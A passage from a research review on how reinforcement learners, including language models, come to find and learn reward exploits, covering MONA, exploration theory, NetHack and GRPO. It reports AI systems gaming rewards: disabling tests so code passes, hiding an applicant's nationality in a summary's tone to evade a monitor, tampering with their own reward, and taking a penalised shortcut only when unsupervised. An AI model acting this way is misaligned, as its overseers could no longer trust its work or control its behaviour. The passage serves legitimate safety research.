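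They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world built with REALab, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. The agent received feedback only as the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw like any other object. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

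| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The drop from 78% to 18% or 26% reflects both a shorter window and the much better guidance that approval gave the agent on the task. The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner, though it uses only two runs of each learner. The agents with ordinary approval tampered when their route to the apples passed the blocks, but did not detour to reach the blocks.

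Penalising tampering worked much worse. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode of an agent it had not seen before. They then penalised a standard learner and ended the episode whenever the detector found tampering. Training still credited undetected tampering, so the learner eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering an early end.

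### Training each step for its own reward

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, relies on a short window to prevent exploits that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The two objectives are:

- ordinary training: r(s, a) + the expected later rewards
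- MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The researchers split each episode into single steps before the update, so a reward at step two no longer affects the credit for step one.

They tested this in three environments. In one, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that must pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that it had not written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Across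 ten runs of each method, learners trained with either one tried the exploit during training. MONA therefore met the sampling condition, but its learners did not acquire the exploit because the first step received no credit for the second.

The loan environment requires a model to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then to accept or reject it from the summary alone. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Cash flow predicts the correct decision in 70% of cases, and nationality predicts it in all of them, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Models trained in the ordinary way exceeded this, although a monitor almost never found nationality in their summaries. They had learned to convey it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.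 Their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. Models trained with MONA reached about 0.4, and the change did not affect them.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box the agent pushes into the hole earns 1 point, but the episode ends if a camera sees a box go in. The exploit is to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that a PPO agent with ordinary training used the exploit in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures come from the original researchers' released data rather than a new run, so they confirm only what the data contain.

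In a later experiment, the MONA team started from a policy that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This is further evidence that MONA works by not crediting the exploit with its payoff, rather than by keeping the agent from trying it.

#### The cost in performance

MONA gives up good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer cannot see their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved of it at the time. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but suggest it for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

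A MONA agent can outperform its overseer, however. If approval equals the value of continuing with the overseer's policy, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as that policy from every situation. It picks the best next action according to the overseer's forecast, and that action can be better than the one the overseer would have taken.

Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in Camera Dropbox with one that simple classifiers learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each set-up once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to exploit anything, so this result does not show whether learned approval would stay safe with more training.

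### Exploits that remain possible

Neither method stops an exploit that earns its reward within the window. In the programming environment, a model can write code that looks up the expected answer to each test, and MONA rewards this because it takes only one step. The protection therefore depends on what the designers count as a step. If one action is a whole instruction to another program, it may contain an entire exploit.

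A longer exploit can also develop by accident if its first step happens to earn reward or approval. Once the agent takes that step routinely, the remaining steps may fit inside the window, so Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that a short window excludes long exploits. Shortening the window also does not always reduce total reward. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent trained with a one-step window ends up with 91 points, while one trained with a two-step window ends up with −91.

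Approval that depends on outcomes can restore the missing credit. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because a successful hint now earned approval immediately. An overseer who only forecasts outcomes can cause the same problem by approving a summary that they expect to lead to correct decisions, without noticing that it gives away the nationality. In the faulty game, an overseer who noticed that certain openings tend to precede high scores might approve of them without knowing about the fault.

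Developers can also act as an outer loop when they train several versions of a system and keep the one with the best long-term results. This selects much more weakly than population-based training because it involves fewer candidates and fewer rounds. Choosing one of 20 runs can make a habit at most 20 times as likely as it is in a single run. If only one run in a million settles on a particular ten-press opening, the chosen run has at most a one in 50,000 chance of having it. But if one run in ten acquires a habit that raises reward in later episodes, a set of 20 will include at least one such run 88% of the time, and developers who compare long-term scores will favour it.

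## Whether the limit comes from lacking a model or from random search

An agent that starts each game with random presses needs 1.1 trillion episodes, on average, to hit a particular 20-press sequence. Two things could explain this failure equally well. The agent has no model to predict what the scoring program does, so it can't work out the right presses, and it explores only by chance. Theoretical results on learners that explore deliberately without a model, and on learners that start with a set of candidate models, help separate the two explanations.

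### Deliberate exploration without a model

Q-learning has no model, but it can still explore efficiently if it favours actions it has rarely taken, as Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved for environments with a limited number of states. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the total reward it misses over all its episodes compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the regret of their best version is at most of the order

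√(H³SAT)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters only in shorter runs. No algorithm, with or without a model, can guarantee regret below the order of √(H²SAT), and the best model-based algorithms reach that limit. The model-free version is therefore worse by a factor of √H, or about 4.5 for an episode of 20 presses. Even this gap has since closed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) credits later model-free work, published as *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020), with matching the limit.

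A simpler version of the algorithm by Jin and colleagues has regret of order √(H⁴SAT). It keeps an estimate for each action in each state at each step of the episode, and works as follows:

1. Set every estimate to H, the highest possible return when each step earns at most 1.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm never picks an action at random.
3. Count how many times, t, the agent has now taken this action in this state at this step. Calculate an exploration bonus of c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor.
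4. Move the estimate a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the way towards the sum of the reward just received, the value of the next state and the exploration bonus. The value of a state is its highest estimate, capped at H.

The exploration bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits. It is large enough that, with high probability, no estimate ever falls below the action's true value under the best policy, so early bad luck can't make the agent overlook a good action. If the agent takes an action that is noticeably worse than its estimate, the estimate falls and the agent turns to another one.

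Optimism also spreads backwards, because a state with untried actions has a high estimated value, which raises the estimate for the action that leads to it. The agent therefore keeps returning to states with untried actions and then goes one step further. An agent that explores randomly has to repeat the whole route by chance each time.

The fraction in step 4, (H + 1)/(H + t), gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of the visits. A fraction of 1/t would weight all past updates equally, including early ones that relied on poor estimates for later states. Jin and colleagues call the choice of (H + 1)/(H + t) crucial for keeping regret from growing exponentially with episode length.

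They contrast their algorithm with ε-greedy Q-learning on a "combination lock", a chain in which a single wrong action during the first half of the episode rules out any reward. If all estimates start at zero, none changes until the first reward arrives, so the learner needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes. With four actions and 20 correct choices in a row, that is again 1.1 trillion episodes.

The faulty game would be such a lock if the screen showed, after each press, whether all the presses so far were right. If nothing else earns points, the same presses always have the same result, and each new estimate simply replaces the old one, then high starting estimates are enough, even without an exploration bonus. The learner keeps four estimates for the first press and eight for each of the 19 later ones, because the earlier presses may or may not all have been right. That makes 156 estimates,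 which all start at the value of the exploit. Every failed episode lowers at least one of them to zero, but the estimates for the 20 correct presses never fall, so the agent can fail at most 136 times before it completes the sequence.

The general guarantee is much looser because it also covers environments with random outcomes. For the simpler algorithm, it requires about H⁵SA/ε² steps to find a policy within ε of the best return. If ε is half the value of the exploit, that is about 100 million steps, or five million episodes of 20 presses, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of episodes grows with the fourth power of the episode length, while random search takes four times as long for each extra press.

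Policy-gradient methods can also benefit from deliberate exploration. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) list plain policy gradient alongside ε-greedy Q-learning in *PC-PG* as needing exponentially many samples. Their own model-free policy-gradient algorithm, also called PC-PG, needs only polynomially many. It builds up a collection of policies that together reach many different states, and continues training from the states they reach. On a long chain like the one where the policy gradient almost vanishes, an earlier policy can take the agent most of the way, so the agent no longer has to cover the whole distance by chance.

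A model would not make up for random exploration. If an agent pressed buttons at random for 100 million episodes, it would probably never get past the first 13 or so correct presses, so a model built from its data could not predict what the remaining seven do.

### What the screen has to show

These guarantees hold only if the number of states is manageable and the state the agent observes determines what can happen next. Neither paper discusses hidden scoring faults, so applying the theorems to the faulty game is an inference. In the original game, nothing on the screen shows whether a press was right.

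If the screen reflects every earlier press, the agent can meet about 367 billion different screens before its 20th press. A screen that follows a correct press is no more novel than one that follows a wrong press, so an exploration bonus does not steer the agent toward correct presses. At best, the bonus stops the agent from repeating failed sequences, and the agent still needs 550 billion episodes on average to find the correct one.

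If the screen shows only the number of presses so far, there are just 20 different screens and 80 combinations of screen and button. The agent soon tries all 80, and the exploration bonus shrinks without leading it to the sequence. The theorem does not cover this case, because whether a press is right depends on earlier presses that the screen does not show.

The same applies to novelty bonuses, which engineers use in larger environments to reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar observations. They can help the agent find a long exploit without understanding the fault, but only if the correct steps lead to observations the agent hasn't seen before.

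### Where a model makes an exponential difference

Some environments give a model-based learner an enormous advantage. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, using a definition of "model-free" based on what information an algorithm can use. A model-free algorithm starts with a set G of functions that score actions, such as candidate value functions or policies. When the agent observes a situation x, the algorithm receives the score g(x, a) for every function g in G and every action a, but never x itself. The definition includes Q-learning and policy-gradient methods.

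Their Theorem 2 concerns a family of at most 2^H environments that share a reward function but differ in their dynamics. It has two parts:

- A model-based algorithm that has the whole family as its candidate models finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- A model-free algorithm receives the optimal value functions and policies of the same candidates. If its number of episodes grows more slowly than 2^H, then in some environment of the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up more than 1/2 below the best return, where the best return is 1.

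The environments in the proof resemble the faulty game with an informative final screen. The agent chooses between two actions at each step, and only one sequence earns the reward. The state records the actions taken so far. The final state is the same record with a "2" in place of each wrong action.

A learner with the right candidate models can use these marks. With two actions, a single failed episode reveals the whole sequence, because the other action was right wherever there is a 2. In the four-button game, the learner could try a different button wherever it saw a mark, and would complete all 20 presses by its fourth episode at the latest.

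The model-free algorithm, as Sun and colleagues define it, cannot observe the marks. Every candidate value function gives 0 to any final state that contains at least one 2. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish an attempt with one wrong press from an attempt with 20, and has to search the sequences one by one.

The model-based guarantee requires the set of candidate models to contain the true dynamics. Sun and colleagues point out that this can be a much stronger requirement than having the true value function in a set of candidate value functions. In the faulty game, at least one candidate model would have to include both the fault and the way the final screen marks mistakes, so a set of models based on the game's manual would not meet the requirement.

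The guarantee is also loose for short sequences. For 18 two-way choices, the general formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes, even before dividing by ε², although there are only 262,144 sequences to try. The exponential advantage describes how the numbers grow as sequences get longer. In this example, reading the marks is far quicker than the formula suggests.

The result for model-free algorithms depends on which functions G contains. Sun and colleagues show that adding value functions for some other simple rewards lets a model-free algorithm reconstruct the final state, after which it needs only a constant number of episodes. In a small environment where G contains every possible value function, the algorithm loses no information under their definition. The theorem may also not apply to a neural network that receives the whole screen. But a plain policy-gradient learner would still not use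 marks that appear after the last press, because its update depends only on the actions, their probabilities and the rewards.

The model loses its advantage if the final screen has no marks. Another proof by Sun and colleagues covers environments in which the state is again the list of past actions. Every sequence earns a reward with probability 0.5, except one that earns it with probability 0.5 + ε. The proof shows that, with K actions, any algorithm needs on the order of K^(H−1)/ε² episodes, even if its candidate models include the true one. As with exhaustive search, trying one sequence gives no information about the rest. The original faulty game has the same structure, so a model-based learner would fail to find the 20 presses for the same reason as a model-free one.

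The table shows how many episodes each kind of learner needs to complete the 20 presses for the first time, assuming that the same presses always have the same result and that nothing else earns points.

| What the screen shows | Random presses | Optimistic Q-learning | Model-based learner whose candidates include the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each press, whether all presses so far are right | 1.1 trillion on average | at most 137 | at most 61 |
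| Every press so far, with wrong ones marked at the end | 1.1 trillion on average | at least 550 billion on average | at most 4 |
| Every press so far, without marks | 1.1 trillion on average | at least 550 billion on average | 550 billion on average |

Random search is the main obstacle when progress is visible after every press. When the only clue is in the final screen, success depends on the learner's ability to interpret it, which a suitable model makes possible. When there is no clue, neither deliberate exploration nor a model of the right general form is enough.

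### Planning an exploit that has never occurred

Planning, unlike learning from reward, lets an agent carry out an exploit on purpose the first time. If engineers gave a planner the game's scoring code as its model, it might find the faulty sequence without ever having hit on it by chance in an episode. It would still have to search, and trying 1.1 trillion sequences in simulation would also take a lot of computation. But a planner that could analyse the code might find the list of presses that triggers the bonus in it.

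This works only if the model includes the fault. A model learned from experience is also subject to the sampling condition. If none of the agent's 100 million episodes contained the 20 presses, its data contain no bonus, and even a model that fits the data perfectly may not predict one. In that case, the planner would not favor those presses over any others.

A planner can also combine parts of an exploit that it has experienced separately. Suppose ten presses open a hidden menu, and some episodes start in this menu, where another ten presses add points. A planner that had learned both parts could put them together even if no episode had contained all 20 presses. Q-learning could do the same without a model if the agent could see when the menu was open, because a high value for the menu would raise the estimates for the presses that open it.

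### Errors in learned models

A learned model also contains errors, and a planner can exploit those instead of faults in the real game. *RENEW* (2026) describes how this happens when a learner trains its policy on imagined episodes that the model generates. If the model gets some transitions wrong, the policy can learn to seek them out, which earns high returns in the imagined episodes but not in the real environment. For example, a model of the faulty game might wrongly predict a bonus for a harmless opening, and the agent would play that opening and earn nothing. Such mistakes do make the agent try new sequences, but these are no more likely than random ones to trigger the real fault unless the model's errors are related to it.

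*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is hard to rule out. Let J be the expected return of a policy under the true dynamics, and J′ its expected return under the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

so that the model favours the policy that is worse in reality. The paper considers sets of policies that include some policy together with all small variations of it. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the true dynamics do, or one of the two gives every policy the same return. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which a weaker guarantee holds: planning over a short enough period limits the damage that errors can do.

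*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a measurement consistent with this, comparing predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The differences were small over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the planning horizon was probably short enough to keep them small, and that replanning at every step may have helped correct errors. But a short horizon would also prevent a planner from accounting for the reward at the end of a long exploit.

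Another common defence is to make the agent avoid situations that its model predicts poorly. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) cites MOReL, which discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO, which lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. Both do the opposite of an exploration bonus. This should make the agent less likely to exploit the model's errors, but also less likely to try a rare sequence of actions that triggers a real fault. A learner with a model may therefore explore less than one without, depending on how its designers treat uncertainty.

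### Directed exploration in video games

Engineers have long used deliberate exploration on Atari games in which random play almost never scores. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed around 2019, became the best-known example through its high scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouped by a coarse version of the screen. It returns to one of them, for instance by restoring a saved game state, and explores at random from there. It does not need to learn a model of the game.

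If the faulty game showed whether the presses so far were right, such a method could save the game after the tenth correct press and have a one-in-four chance of finding the 11th on each attempt. Without visible progress, nothing would distinguish that saved state from a million others. Restoring saved states is itself a large advantage. Jin and colleagues note that if a learner can test any action in any state directly, even trying every action in every state equally often is efficient, and model-free methods are almost as efficient as the best model-based ones.

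Novelty bonuses can also distract an agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red. Its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had seen. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and moving characters kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. An exploration bonus is part of the reward, so an agent can exploit it like any other reward. In this case, the exploit was much easier to find than the route to the next town.

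#### The oracle in NetHack

Deliberate exploration has also led a model-free learner to an exploit that other methods had missed. In the game NetHack, the player explores a dungeon whose levels are different each time. In the oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained an agent on this task using PPO and an added exploration reward based on a language model's preferences.

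To create this reward, they showed Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of short messages from the game and asked which was preferable. They then trained a smaller network to predict its choices and used that network's scores as extra reward. The language model never chose the agent's actions. A message earned less each time it reappeared in an episode, which gave the agent an incentive to make different things happen.

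The agent reached a success rate of about 30%, on a task where no method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.) But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate, so that monsters appear as other creatures.
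3. Approach a monster without attacking it, and stay alive until it happens to look like the oracle.

The success check tested whether something that looked like the oracle was next to the agent. It did not account for hallucination, so it recorded the task as complete.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues also tested random network distillation, which rewards an agent for observations that a network predicts poorly, usually because they are unfamiliar. Agents trained with this method did not learn useful behaviour on the oracle task, and two other novelty methods did no better. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers attributed the discovery to a more powerful search, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

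That explanation fits the sampling condition. The extra reward encouraged the agent to fight and survive, which made it more likely to meet a yellow mold and live long enough to benefit. Neither PPO nor the reward network had a model of how the software detected success. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the extra reward also arrived soon after useful actions, which made credit assignment easier. The language model also contributed information about which events in a game are promising, which a plain novelty bonus lacks.

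When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the agent instead learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real oracle. An exploration reward can therefore make an exploit more or less likely, depending on which behaviour it encourages first.

### Agents that learn to plan

Even if a training algorithm has no model, the agent it produces may have one. In an online debate about AI safety, one participant argued that training will probably favour such agents. A policy that only repeats what earned reward in the past has to go through a series of losses before its behaviour changes, while a planner can foresee a change in its environment or adapt after a single reward. If planners earn more reward, training will select for them, perhaps with an outer loop such as population-based training. A model-free algorithm could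 therefore produce an agent that plans its exploits.

Another participant replied that planners do better only under three conditions. Their internal model must be accurate enough that the action it rates highest is actually good. Nothing in the environment may exploit the model's errors. And there must be no policy without planning that performs better with the same computing power and is easier for training to find. The participant doubted that all three hold outside toy problems, citing strong Go programs, which lose to opponents trained to exploit their misjudgements.

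The first participant answered that errors and hostile opponents are at least as much of a problem for policies that don't plan. Overestimates can even help by leading the agent to explore. Go programs that search ahead, such as AlphaZero, outperform those that rely on a policy alone.

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied confirms that model-free training can produce an agent that plans, so the objection is right on that point. But the planner won't necessarily include the scoring fault in its model. The bonus cannot select for knowledge of the fault until the agent has collected that bonus in some episode. Before then, an agent that represents the fault correctly but does not act on it earns no more than one that doesn't represent it at all.

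An agent that plans could still have a better chance of finding an exploit. If unusual inputs had led to reward elsewhere in training, it might have learned to test them systematically, and it could follow up clues that a simpler policy would ignore. This would make exploits with visible signs of progress much easier to find. Without any clue, the agent would still have to try the sequences one by one, unless it had learned about the fault from another source, as a language model might from its training text.

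## Language models that know of exploits before training

An agent that knows nothing about the faulty game needs 1.1 trillion episodes, on average, to make the 20 correct presses by luck. Suppose instead that the agent is a language model whose training text included a page describing the fault. If the model gives each correct press a probability of 80%, it completes the sequence about once in 87 episodes. The same model-free algorithm as before can then train the model.

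Language models are a mixed case because they can describe computers, test files and graders (programs that score an answer) before they have earned any reward. They learn about these in pretraining, by predicting enormous amounts of text, including manuals, program code and discussions of how people test software.

A language model can even be likely to write a long exploit on its first attempt. A learner that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵⁰ attempts to produce a particular 30-token command, but a model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 97% writes the command in 40% of its attempts.

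Pretraining can teach a language model about common weaknesses, such as an answer file the agent can read, but not about a fault that nobody has written about.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability the starting model already gives to high-reward behaviour. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

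C = max over x and y of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π₀ is the starting model, and π\* is the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from π₀. A large coefficient means poor coverage.

For a single exploit, C is about 1/p. Suppose the exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting model carries out the exploit with probability p. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives

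C = e^(1/β) / (1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1))

When the penalty is weak enough for p·e^(1/β) to be far above 1, the coverage coefficient C is almost exactly 1/p, which is the average wait for the first occurrence of the exploit. With p at one in a million and β at 0.05, C is about 998,000, and the best policy uses the exploit in 99.8% of its responses. With β at 0.1, C is about 21,600, because the stronger penalty limits the best policy to using the exploit in 2.2% of its responses.

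Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many responses an algorithm samples from the model, and how many of them it has scored. They study policies that adjust the starting model's probabilities using d numerical features of each response. If rewards differ by at most 1 and d is at least 1/β³, an algorithm that scores less than an eighth of all possible responses may have to sample at least on the order of

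min( C, e^(1/(2β)) )

responses. The proof hides the reward in a single response that the starting model rarely produces. An algorithm can search through the policy's possible settings, which takes exponentially long in d, or draw about C responses from the starting model until the hidden one turns up.

An algorithm can keep the number of scored responses low even when coverage is poor. An earlier algorithm called XPO, which adds an exploration bonus, needs about d²/ε² scores to come within ε of the best policy, regardless of coverage. An algorithm that scores only what its current policy produces can need about as many scores as the coverage coefficient, C. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the starting model but scores one only when its features differ enough from those of the responses already scored. A larger C increases the number of samples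 it needs but not the number of scores.

This saving depends on features that let the score of one response predict the scores of others. In the original faulty game, a failed sequence gives no information about the others, so each sequence would need its own feature. The number of features, d, would then be 1.1 trillion, and the guarantee of d²/ε² scores would be worse than trying every sequence.

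Under stronger assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. For 20 presses with a probability of 25% each, that would lower the coefficient from 1.1 trillion to four. But the features of an unfinished response would have to predict the reward it can still lead to, and the original game doesn't provide that information.

### Comparing attempts in groups

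Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a learned value estimate. It works as follows:

1. Let the model attempt the same task G times.
2. Score the attempts and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards.
3. Give every token in an attempt the advantage (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

If each attempt earns either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the number of successes. For a group of eight they are:

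| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing, which is also why plain training made no progress on the star-shaped graphs that Prakash and Buvanesh tested. Neither does a group in which every attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group provides a signal is

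1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If each attempt independently has probability p of using an exploit, the chance that a group of eight includes both attempts that use it and attempts that don't is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, 99% when p is 50%, and 7.7% when p is 99%.

A lone success in a group of G has the largest possible advantage, √(G − 1). The mean is then 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage is (1 − 1/G) divided by √(G − 1)/G. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 2.47 instead of 2.65 for a group of eight.) While an exploit is rare and nothing else earns reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average push towards it about √(G − 1) times as strong as in the ordinary update. The exploit takes just as long to occur for the first time, but the learner then needs fewer occurrences to acquire it.

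The size of the advantage also depends on how well honest attempts do. If they already earn full reward, an exploit earns the same as the other attempts in its group and gains no advantage. If honest attempts usually fail, the exploit may be the only attempt that earns reward. Lyu and colleagues tested this by dividing their mathematics problems into a hard set, which the untrained model solved in 16.6% of attempts, and an easy set, which it solved in 76.1%. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set was used. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. A pattern expected to earn 1.92 rewards per update spread on the hard problems, while one expected to earn 9.4 did not spread on the easy ones.

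### How many successful groups a run needs

A single successful group is rarely enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many it takes, using small language models. They controlled each model's prior knowledge completely by training it from scratch on nine million artificial puzzle games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two or three failures with the key, the best choice is to switch. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching in time, then applied a version of GRPO.

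When the games included the switch in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned it, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was one in 232 or lower. Training instead reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the familiar key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won, calculated from the starting model. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. A second success in the same group added little. With 102,400 total attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned when attempts were in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with fewer.

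If the same threshold applied to an exploit with p = 0.001, training with groups of eight would take about 35,000 attempts to produce 35 successful groups. But the threshold differs between tasks and training settings, and the study covers puzzles rather than exploits.

The models also generalised. In each run, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested pairs of tools and obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from its successes elsewhere. Rewarding exploits in some environments could likewise make similar exploits more probable in another.

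### Exploits introduced before or early in training

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on easier exploits, which led the models, in rare cases, to tamper with their own reward. The result probably reflects both prior knowledge and learning from reward. A pretrained model could already know what reward code is, and training on the easier exploits made it more likely to use that knowledge.

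In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of exploits before reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), they found that a model that learns to exploit coding environments can go on to show deception-like and sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests. The experiment shows the effect of prior knowledge followed by reinforcement, but because the researchers supplied that knowledge, it cannot show how long a model would have taken to find the exploits unaided.

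*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference such knowledge makes through an experiment run with and without it. Models received an arithmetic puzzle as two program files, one containing the problem and the other the test. A model could solve the puzzle or alter either file so that the test passed anyway. The reward depended on the test, and the researchers separately checked whether the answer was right.

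They first trained eight ordinary models with GRPO. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six became better at the puzzle. All eight had presumably seen plenty of program code and tests in pretraining, so this general knowledge was not enough to make every model learn to cheat.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had followed the common practice of keeping only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, two models that had not cheated before reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated even after fine-tuning.

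The examples also influenced which exploit the models learned. A model that had seen them disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a model that learned to cheat without them changed the problem to match an answer it could calculate. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. All three learned to cheat more slowly at 5% than at the higher shares, as the sampling condition predicts if more cheating examples raise p. The cheating in the fine-tuned models therefore came from both prior knowledge and training, since prior knowledge made the exploit frequent enough for training to reinforce it.

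### Exploits that models found during training

Models can also find exploits that nobody has demonstrated to them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text. Each world gives the agent an observed reward and also records a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the available actions but does not explain how to earn reward.

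In one experiment, four versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained using GRPO with groups of four. In the Boat Race world, the agent is meant to complete laps but earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that later emerged. During training, they learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. In the two largest models, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near zero.

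Complete laps earn a hidden reward of almost 50, but hardly more observed reward than the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model that the researchers tested without training it on these worlds, completed laps, averaging 48 in hidden reward and 24 in observed reward. The four trained models never sampled a complete lap, so training could not reinforce it. Here the sampling condition prevented learning of the intended behaviour, not of the exploit.

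The exploit takes only two moves, so an agent moving at random would also find it quickly. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the lack of exploration to the models' initial competence, since the models could read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward. Both chance and prior ability probably contributed, but a two-move exploit requires no knowledge of how the software calculates the score.

In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the models learned to take it when the supervisor was absent. Crediting individual steps did not prevent this. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit, but the models settled on it once they found the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

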